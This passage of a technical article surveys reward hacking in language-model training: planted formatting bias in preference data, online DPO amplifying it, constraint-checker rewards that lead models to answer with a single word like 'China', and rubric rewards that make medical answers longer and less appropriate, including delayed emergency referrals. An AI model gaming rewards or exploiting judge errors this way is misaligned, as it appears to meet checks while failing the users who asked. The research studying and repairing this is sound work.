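where $f(y)$ is 1 if the answer has a list and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the bonus for a list, and $q$ covers everything else. The two answers in a planted pair have the same $q$, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(c)$. As in DPO with perfectly consistent labels, no finite value minimises it. In all the other pairs, neither answer has a list, so $c$ cancels out. However many of these pairs there are, they can't push $c$ back down. The share of planted pairs therefore only affects how far $c$ rises before training stops.

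In a real network, the same weights produce both $q$ and $c$, so ordinary pairs can affect the bonus indirectly. But the network starts from a language model that already writes both lists and paragraphs, so it probably only has to connect a feature it can recognise to the score. When 0.7% of pairs are planted, each batch of 128 contains about one, so the network gets several hundred chances to learn that connection during training.

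If the labels disagreed, $c$ would stay finite. If lists were the only difference and people preferred them 65.5% of the time, the best bonus would be $\log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$. A reward model with this bonus would still score the list version higher in every pair, because even a small bonus decides a comparison between otherwise identical texts. The removal test thus measures how consistently a judge prefers a feature and gives little information about the size of the bonus. This may partly explain why a mild imbalance in preference data becomes a strong one in reward models, a pattern that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes for length.

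### From the reward model to the policy

The planted preferences affected answers even without further training. Zhang and colleagues used best-of-n, sampling up to 256 answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and keeping the one that the reward model biased towards both patterns scored highest. The share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

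For the main training experiment, they used the same reward model but started from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold type. They compared three methods on the same 60,000 prompts:

- Offline DPO drew five answers per prompt from the starting model, paired the best with the worst, and trained on all the pairs.
- Online DPO did this in three rounds of 20,000 prompts. Each round drew answers from the latest policy, which also became the new reference policy.
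- PPO scored new answers from the current policy throughout training.

The table also gives each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
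| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The AlpacaEval win rate roughly tripled with online DPO. However, this benchmark corrects only for length, and its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also favours formatting. The mathematics scores changed much less. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from better content.

The comparison also lacks a matching run with an unbiased reward model. Other teams had trained two public models from the same starting point, using reward models that learned from larger preference datasets. These give some idea of what would have happened without the planted labels. One, trained with online DPO, used bold type in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other, trained with PPO, used bold type in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. Ordinary preference data can thus produce as much formatting as a planted bias.

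### Why online training amplifies the bias

Offline DPO trains only on answers that the starting model wrote, and only 0.37% of those contained bold type. With five independent answers per prompt, only 1.8% of prompts would have at least one answer with bold type. The policy can't learn anything directly about bold type from the other prompts.

After its first round of 20,000 prompts, the online policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after all 60,000. If bold then appeared in about 4% of its answers, at least one of five new answers would contain it for 19% of prompts. The second round would have ten times as many useful comparisons as the first, and the number would keep growing as bold became more common. These figures assume that answers to the same prompt are independent, which they are not, so they only illustrate the size of the effect.

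The changing reference policy adds to this. For a fixed score $S$, the factor $e^{S/\beta}$ now applies once per round, so after $k$ rounds the best policy is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{kS(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds therefore have the same optimum as one round with a third of the drift penalty. In the deposit example at $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the false answer B against A would rise 4.5-fold after one round and 90-fold after three.

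Real training stops short of these optima. In the experiment, the odds of an answer containing bold rose about 12-fold with offline DPO and about 100-fold with online DPO. Three rounds that each raised the odds 12-fold would have raised them more than 1,600-fold. Perhaps growth slowed because bold type doesn't suit many prompts.

Online DPO changed both the answers and the reference policy, so the experiment can't separate their effects. PPO normally keeps its original reference policy and still produced far more bold than offline DPO, so new answers probably matter a good deal. But the PPO run also used a penalty coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which could also explain some of the difference. Developers still have reason to accept the risk, because online methods usually perform better, as *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) notes.

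### Deleting the formatted examples

The simplest repair is to delete every training pair that contains a list or bold type. Zhang and colleagues removed 57% of their pairs this way. The resulting reward model was close to neutral in the removal test, at 49.0% for bold and 52.5% for lists, but its accuracy fell on all four parts of RewardBench.

Deleting formatted examples also didn't stop policies from using more formatting. In a separate offline DPO experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct still came to use more bold type and lists when the reward model was trained without formatted examples. That reward model had preferred bold 57.5% of the time, only just outside the range of chance, so the change in the policy is the stronger evidence.

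This likely happens because deletion removes evidence against formatting as well as evidence for it. The reward model started from a chat model that already used bold type in over 40% of its answers, and nothing in the filtered data would correct a preference it had inherited. Formatted answers may also be longer or better organised, and a reward model can favour those qualities without having seen a list in training.

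Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs instead of deleting them. In each added pair, the version with an exaggerated feature was the rejected one, the reverse of the planting method. Across five features, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models maintained their overall RewardBench performance.

### A reward model with two heads

Zhang and colleagues instead kept the formatted pairs and gave the reward model two output layers, or heads. One head, $r_Q$, is meant to score quality and the other, $r_F$, formatting. Training applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to their sum, so the two heads together must explain the labels. It then adds a second loss:

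$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{format}} = \lambda\big(|\rho(r_Q, n)| - \rho(r_F, n)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Lowering this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with formatting towards zero and raises the format head's. If a label reflects a liking for lists, the format head can account for it and the quality head doesn't have to. Developers then use only the quality head as the reward. (The paper names the format head at this point, which is evidently a slip.)

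Bold type is rare, so many batches contain little or none of it, and the correlation becomes unstable or undefined. At first, this reduced accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions from 98.3% to 81.5% with $\lambda = 0.2$ and a correction for bold alone. The researchers fixed the problem by grouping formatted pairs together and skipping the correlation loss for batches without formatting.

The next table compares the methods. The last four columns give accuracy on the parts of RewardBench, excluding pairs in which only one answer was formatted.

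| Reward model | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The two-headed model removed nearly all the measurable preference for formatting and kept its accuracy. However, a correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If answers with zero, one and two bold phrases were equally common and earned 0, 1 and 0 points, the correlation would be zero even though bold type determined the reward.

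*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a small classifier that predicts how two answers differ in format from the reward model's internal representation. Training penalises the reward model for information that helps the classifier. The resulting model scored 51.2% for bold and 52.0% for lists. It beat the two-headed model on every part of RewardBench except ordinary chat, scoring 80.1% on hard chat. But it started from Llama 3.1, and the figures for the other methods match the earlier Llama 3 results exactly, so the newer starting model may explain some of the improvement.

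Zhang and colleagues used the two-headed model to rank eight chatbots. All four Llama models dropped one to three places from their positions in an ordinary reward model's ranking, while the Claude and GPT-4 models rose. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with the two-headed model, and Lamparth and colleagues showed for length that a good score on fixed answers doesn't guarantee a good result after training.

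These repairs, like matching pairs on length, help only with features developers already know to look for. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts bold marks, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

### A judge that always adds points for structure

The deposit rule adds 0.15 points to any answer that contains a list. In the removal test, it would prefer the version with the list 100% of the time, as long as the keywords and the length band stayed the same. None of the judges that Zhang and colleagues tested was that consistent.

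In real pairs, other differences can outweigh the list. Each keyword is worth 0.083 points, so a list outweighs one extra keyword but not two. If two answers match in heading and length, each has an even chance of containing any given keyword, and only one has a list, the answer with the list would win 81% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the human labels that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined.

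Such pairs would also be common. If 27% of answers have lists, as in the training experiment's starting model, only one of two independent answers would have a list 39% of the time. The planted bias required well under 1% of pairs. The rule's labels depend less purely on formatting, because the answers also differ in content, but the bonus pushes all of them in the same direction.

If the score serves as a direct reward in GRPO, training is online, so writing more lists can lead to more lists being rewarded. This stops only when every answer in a group has a list, because they all then get the same bonus. A rule that rewarded each list item would have no such limit. But if the policy never writes the rewarded feature, training has nothing to reinforce, as a later experiment with particular words illustrates.

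Deleting a formatting bonus from a hand-written rule is much easier than retraining a reward model. Soumik recommends normalising the formatting before judging, which a program can do by stripping the markdown. But the length and keyword terms could still favour answers that contain lists, and if DPO then trains on the original texts, it will raise the probability of the lists too. Counting the lists and bold type in the policy's answers after each round would reveal this with very little compute.

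## Programs that check keywords, length and format

In the experiments so far, length and formatting stood in for a quality that no program could measure, but sometimes the user wants the surface feature itself. An online form may accept at most 50 words, and software that reads a model's output may need valid JSON. Researchers call such requirements verifiable constraints because a short program can check them. The program is nearly always right about the constraint, but using it as a reward is still risky because it checks only part of what the user asked for, and training on that part can make the rest of the response much worse.

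### IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its 541 prompts combine ordinary requests with constraints of 25 types, such as using a word a set number of times, writing a minimum number of words, or avoiding commas. Zhou and colleagues wanted a test that didn't need human raters or an LLM judge. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts, and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, did so in 43.1%.

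Even these checks can misjudge an answer. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text match fails. IFEval therefore also has a loose score. The program tries eight versions of the answer, with and without the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This can wrongly accept an answer that is too long, because removing a line shortens it.

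By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. They wrote 58 new types for IFBench, a second benchmark with 300 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The *IFBench Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, has since shown a top score of 83.3%. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reports that the benchmark counts towards the company's overall index of model ability.

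### A reward without the request in it

The same programs can supply a reward for training. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checking function replaces the reward model. About half of the project's 30,000 training prompts included constraints, and the rest were mathematics problems.

A common form of the reward is the share of constraints that an answer meets:

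$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(c_i, y)$$

Here $c_i$ is one of the $n$ constraints, $y$ is the answer, and $v_i$ is 1 if $y$ meets $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. The request $x$ does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who keeps the deposit. The answer must use the word *deposit* three times, contain no commas, and be at most 50 words long.

| Answer | Constraints met | Reward |
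|---|---|---|
| Deposit deposit deposit. | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Write to your landlord and ask for the deposit back. List the deductions you dispute and attach photographs. If the landlord still refuses then take the claim to court. | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The first answer would get the same reward even if the request had been for a tiramisu recipe. Some projects use a stricter rule. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another family of open models, an answer gets 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, so the useful answer would get 0.

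Constraints in training data often have no connection with the request, whereas the six keywords in the original deposit rule came from the subject and ROUGE takes its words from a reference summary. Pyatkin and colleagues drew requests at random from an existing dataset and attached up to six constraints to each, avoiding only combinations that contradict one another. One of their prompts poses a problem about the price of potted flowers and requires the response to include the word *interview* at least five times.

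Checkers can also label preference pairs for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five models and paired one that met all the constraints with one that broke at least one. They then trained the same Tülu 3 model on the same prompts, either with DPO on these pairs or with GRPO on the checkers' reward. GRPO scored well above DPO on IFEval, 89.7% to 79.7%, but only slightly above it on IFBench, 30.6% to 29.3%. Good pairs were hard to find because the five models met all the constraints on only 6% to 26% of the prompts and tended to succeed on the same easy ones. The benchmark scores measure only whether answers meet the constraints, so they don't show which method harmed the answers more.

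### How the answers lose their content

In practice, a reward that ignores the request lowers the quality of the answers, probably because more content makes many constraints harder to meet. Each sentence is another chance to repeat a word too often or include an extra number. If every sentence had a 5% chance of breaking a constraint, a ten-sentence answer would pass 60% of the time and a one-sentence answer 95%, so training would favour the short answer even though nobody asked for one.

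Length requirements cause a different failure. The flower problem also required at least 972 words, four keywords and six highlighted passages. After training, a model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and gave no solution.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the harm to answer quality. They trained five model configurations with GRPO and the reward $r$: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer to an IFBench prompt dealt with the request, ignoring the constraint.

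Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five configurations. Constraints about individual words produced the largest gains in constraint satisfaction, the largest losses of quality, and much shorter answers. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four words, each after "!?!?", but defined none of them. Another prompt asked what a piece of code does and forbade using any word more than five times, and the model answered only "config".

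Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tracked answer length while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on IFTrain, a set of training constraints published by Pyatkin and colleagues. An answer earned 1 for meeting every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The median answer to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of the answers earned at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of alternate history about the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times, the model received full marks for writing only "China".

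Earlier projects had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. *Tulu 3* reports that with a KL penalty of 0.01, the model's answers to constraint prompts no longer had meaningful content. With a penalty of 0.1, most of the printed examples make sense, but when one prompt asked for five paragraphs about measuring a pen, the model wrote only "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on.

### Released models

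Developers use checker rewards to train models that people use, usually alongside other tasks. About 30,000 of the 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts for the larger reasoning models in *Olmo 3* included constraints. The developers dropped the KL penalty and report that this did not cause over-optimisation. Yoon and colleagues compared three Olmo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning. All three met more constraints afterwards but gave worse answers to the requests.

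This comparison can't prove that the checkers were responsible, because the models also trained on mathematics, code and general chat. An LLM judge scored the chat answers for quality, but this offered little protection against poor answers to constraint prompts, which only the checkers scored.

Yoon and colleagues also tested frontier models on IFBench and measured quality by averaging the ratings of three LLM judges. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models they compared did well on requests without added constraints, but those that met the most constraints lost the most quality when one was added. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that was rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which IFBench counts as a success, and the rating dropped to 2.00.

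The pattern among frontier models is a correlation, and developers disclose too little about training to show its cause in each case. The pattern still means that a high IFBench score can come from a model that follows instructions well or from one that ignores the request when a constraint makes it difficult.

### Putting the request back with Bayes' rule

A stronger penalty for drift is the most direct way to prevent such answers, but it also prevents most of the learning. Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty step by step for the smallest Qwen3 model. At the setting where quality returned to its original 3.98, constraint satisfaction had risen only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

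Their own method, CALIF, starts from the probability of an answer $y$ given both the request $x$ and the constraints $c$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x,c) = \frac{p(c \mid x,y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

$$\log p(c \mid x,y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term covers whether the answer meets the constraints, which the checkers measure. The second term is how likely the answer is as a reply to the request alone, which the checker reward leaves out. For example, "China" passes the checkers but is very unlikely as a chapter of a history. If the checkers are exact, the first term is zero for an answer that passes and minus infinity for any other, so the formula selects the most likely reply among those that pass.

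The reference policy can estimate the missing term. Yoon and colleagues use the average log-probability per token:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. For the smallest model, this average was −1.50 before training and −5.91 after training on the checker reward. In other words, the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

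To fix this, Yoon and colleagues tried adding a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ for any answer with a positive checker reward. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and repeated many phrases. Quality dropped to 1.91, lower than with the checkers alone.

Repetition works because a language model assigns high probability to a phrase that has just appeared several times, so each new copy raises the average log-probability. If a 100-token answer averages −1.5 per token, adding 300 tokens of repetition at −0.05 each raises the average to −0.41 and triples $e^{\ell}$ from 0.22 to 0.66. The total log-probability, which is the term in Bayes' rule, falls from −150 to −165, so repetition helps only because the score is an average. Using the total would have the opposite fault, since every extra token lowers it and the shortest answers would do best.

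CALIF keeps the average but pays the bonus only within a range. Before training, the reference policy writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Both answers receive a value of $\ell$ calculated from the request alone. The constrained answer's value, $\ell_0$, is the floor, and the unconstrained answer's value, $\ell_1$, is the ceiling. In the usual case, where the floor is below the ceiling, the reward is

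$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha\,[r > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. An answer below the floor suits the request less well than what the model wrote before training, so it gets no bonus. An answer above the ceiling is more predictable than the model's natural reply, which suggests repetition, so it gets nothing at all.

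The results for the smallest model show that both limits matter.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average $\ell$ | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checkers and unbounded bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
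| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

A bonus of 0.1 preserved quality, and so did one of only 0.001, although the checker reward can be as high as 1. This is probably because GRPO rescales scores within a group. If all eight answers to a prompt meet every constraint and four of them earn the bonus, rescaling gives those four +1 and the others −1, whatever the size of the bonus.

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting point. The gain in constraint satisfaction was 10.3 points smaller than the 18-point gain from the checkers alone. On three benchmarks outside IFBench with broader criteria, the CALIF models beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the models trained on checkers alone did so in 14.

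CALIF takes little extra compute because it reuses the reference policy and needs at most one extra pass through it per answer. Its weakness is that a likely answer need not be a good one. A fluent reply that gives the tenant a false deadline could easily fall within the range. The floor also depends on the quality of the model's own constrained answers before training, so a model that already replies "No. 0 1 2 3 4" would set a very low floor. Yoon and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would correct this habit in a frontier model.

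### Judging the content as well

Other repairs add a second model that looks at what the answer says. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model as a gate. If an answer has a positive checker reward $V$, the reward model gives it a score $S$, and the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } S \le 7 \end{cases}$$

This reward model's average score is about seven. With $V = 1$, a good answer earns 2 and a poor one 0.5, so a poor answer that passes the checks still scores higher than one that fails them all. The gate requires another 8-billion-parameter model during training, and learned reward models have their own length and formatting biases.

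Goldstein and colleagues changed the tasks instead. In their training set, LIFT-Train, most prompts ask for a document with a given outline and attach constraints to individual sections. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward. The other 90% includes ordinary checks on language, capital letters, word counts and emoji, as well as criteria for what a section must discuss, which an LLM judge assesses.

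The same 7-billion-parameter model whose answers had shrunk to 18 words wrote a median of 389 to 534 words throughout training on LIFT-Train. Part of that gap comes from the tasks, since documents are naturally longer than chat answers. But the model also avoided the collapse when trained on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, which is closer in form to IFTrain, so the content criteria are the more likely reason its answers stayed long.

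The mixture of criteria still lets an answer with little content earn part of the score. If a task had as many checkable rules as content criteria, a correct outline filled with the required keywords could earn 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, although Goldstein and colleagues write that a text which meets only the formatting constraints would score close to zero. The judge is also lenient, and accepted 45 of the 78 passages that people had rejected. It has 31 billion parameters and must run once per content criterion.

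*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines checks more strictly. A language model identifies what the user is trying to achieve and judges whether the answer achieves it. The answer scores 1 if it passes this intent check and every other check, and 0 otherwise. For example, a prompt may ask for a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. An answer that just copies `<<title>>` passes a program's check for the brackets but fails the intent check.

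Trip wires test whether a model takes known shortcuts. Each one pairs a prompt that invites a shortcut with a program that detects it. The programs look for copied placeholders, empty list entries, trivial repetition and copied section markers. Their results are never used in the reward, so training does not reward the model for evading them. This is a good use for surface checks, although it can find only known shortcuts.

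The intent check lowered the rate of detected shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. When the checking programs were the only reward, the rate had peaked at 65.7%, and a KL penalty didn't prevent the shortcuts. This method also needs a capable judge. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval and kept its general abilities. With a judge of its own size, the model reached 81.9% on IFEval, but its average on 12 general benchmarks fell from 67.0 to 64.7.

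Three of the four projects report IFBench scores before training, after training on checkers alone, and after the repair. The last column uses a different measure of the answers for each project, so only the direction of change can be compared across projects.

| Repair | Extra model | IFBench | Other measure of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | none | 27.0 → 44.9 → 34.6 | Quality rating: 4.51 → 2.96 → 4.59 |
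| Reward-model gate | 8B reward model | 25.5 → 44.6 → 30 | AlpacaEval: 33.5 → 21.3 → 31.6 |
| LIFT-Train | 31B judge | 27.0 → 43.0 → 27.8 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 → 37.4 → 40.1 |

All three repairs protect the answers but give up much of the gain on IFBench. LIFT-Train keeps almost none of it, partly because its training tasks don't include the kind of constraints used in IFBench. CALIF keeps the most, about 43%.

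Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a bonus from an LLM judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the Tülu 3 model had a quality rating of 5.43 and met 26.9% of the constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% with CALIF. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model also had a higher quality rating but met fewer constraints with the judge. The judge had the same instructions as the final rater, which probably helped the quality ratings for the judge bonus.

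### Whether users want the constraint met

One counterargument is that users who ask for a constraint want it met. Ai2 points out that people ask for a three-sentence summary, or for one word to appear and another to be absent, and that a model can get the topic right and still miss these constraints. If a form rejects anything over 50 words, an excellent 80-word answer is useless. By this argument, CALIF's ten-point drop is a real loss.

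The quality ratings also exaggerate the harm somewhat. The judge rates each answer against the request without its constraint, so it will penalize awkwardness even when the constraint made it unavoidable. For example, a summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet can't sound natural. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints may seem contrived, and ordinary requests probably require fewer such compromises.

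But unavoidable awkwardness can't explain most of the decline. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training. The model had already shown that it could satisfy these constraints and give a better answer, yet training on the checkers still lowered quality by 1.26 points, while under CALIF quality hardly changed (+0.01). On prompts where the model learned to meet a constraint it had previously broken, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checkers alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. The groups contain different prompts for each method, and CALIF may have learned mainly the easier constraints, but the gap is large.

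A user who sets a constraint also wants a task done. A tenant who asks for advice in at most 50 words can't use 80 words of good advice, or a reply that only repeats the word *deposit* three times. An all-or-nothing reward such as IFDecorator's suits these requests better than a sum of separate scores, because a reply can't make up for missing advice by meeting the word limit.

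## Rubric coverage in medical answers

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. An LLM judge reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Rubrics are meant to tie the score to the request, which keyword and length checks don't take into account. Developers use them to train models on questions that no program can grade, including most medical ones. An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase, but the reward still measures how much of a list an answer covers. In two experiments, training on such a reward made medical answers longer and, by most other measures, worse.

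### From a checklist to a reward

*OPD Before RL* (2026) prints part of a rubric from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. A user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone and asks how to fix their posture. Direct instructions for relieving the strain and improving posture earn 9 points, and advice to text less and call more earns 6. An answer loses 5 points if it doesn't recommend professional help for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness, or for new numbness.

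The score is the number of points awarded, divided by the most an answer could earn:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so meeting it lowers the score. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer with the posture advice and the warning would score 9/15, or 0.60. An answer that replaced the warning with the tip about phone calls would score (9 + 6 − 5)/15, or 0.67.

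A model assigns the marks, but people chose the rule that adds them up. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the marks, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes summing or averaging as still the default. Training on rubrics therefore tests coverage scoring without the string matching of ROUGE or the deposit rule.

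Some criteria come close to string matching. Both experiments below took their training prompts and criteria from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces RubricHub's rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Although the rubric includes a request for a brief answer, one criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires that two synonyms for the condition each appear at least twice, and a third requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit".

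A criterion's assigned weight doesn't fully determine how much it counts. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that actually meet it, minus the average for answers that don't. A perfect judge would have a gain of 1 on every yes-or-no criterion. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gains averaged 0.71 and varied widely, so a criterion that the judge assesses badly has less influence than its weight suggests. Rescaling the scores to equalise the gains didn't help. With continuous scores, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly by the reward fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the rescaling also enlarged the errors on badly assessed criteria.

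### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 steps of GRPO, with Doubao-mini judging its answers against the rubric criteria. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions in two ways.

Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which are the same type of checklist as the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes these as behaviours that a panel of physicians strongly agreed on, such as referring emergencies and responding sensibly when the facts are uncertain. The training reward did not include the consensus criteria.

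Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. Most of the decline in appropriateness came early, and in a repeat of the experiment it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Appropriateness also fell in a version with 8 billion parameters, from 62.5 to 29.5.

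In one answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. In another case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever," and the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One requires an emergency referral that is brief and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the model to ask for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency, or to give advice for each likely situation.

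Judges rather than physicians graded these answers, but the result doesn't depend on one judge. On a set of answers that physicians labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched their labels nearly as well as the average physician did (an F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). GPT-5.6-luna's scores were lower overall and showed the same decline, from 33.7 to 14.4. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, the drop was only 8.2 points and coverage rose by 17.7. A developer who evaluated with a judge this similar to the training judge would therefore have seen a large improvement with a modest drawback.

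### Testing a reward by editing answers

Under a weighted sum, every criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

so each percentage point added to $p_i$ earns the same amount, in proportion to $w_i$. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have. Reminding the patient to drink water takes almost nothing. If both carry the same weight, training will raise the reward fastest through the reminder.

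A developer can check for this incentive without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made specific edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a high-risk test the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
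| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Reword the answer and keep its meaning | +1.1 |

Rewording alone changes the reward by about a point, so the effect of deleting the key advice can't be clearly distinguished from noise. An answer could lose its most important sentence, gain one medical term and score higher. The measured penalty for the deletion may be too low, because an answer can repeat its main advice elsewhere. But the reward for naming an item is much larger than the variation from rewording, and it predicts the lists that the trained model later wrote.

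In the same test on the deposit rule, appending the three missing keywords to answer A doubles its score from 0.25 to 0.50, while correcting the false deadline in answer B leaves its score unchanged.

### Marks that the answer did not earn

A model can also gain points from the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

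To separate real improvement from exploited mistakes, they looked only at credit the policy had just gained. They compared each saved version of the policy with the one from 25 steps earlier and defined

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge now marks the criterion as met but did not before. $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. A single approving panel member makes $J$ zero, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

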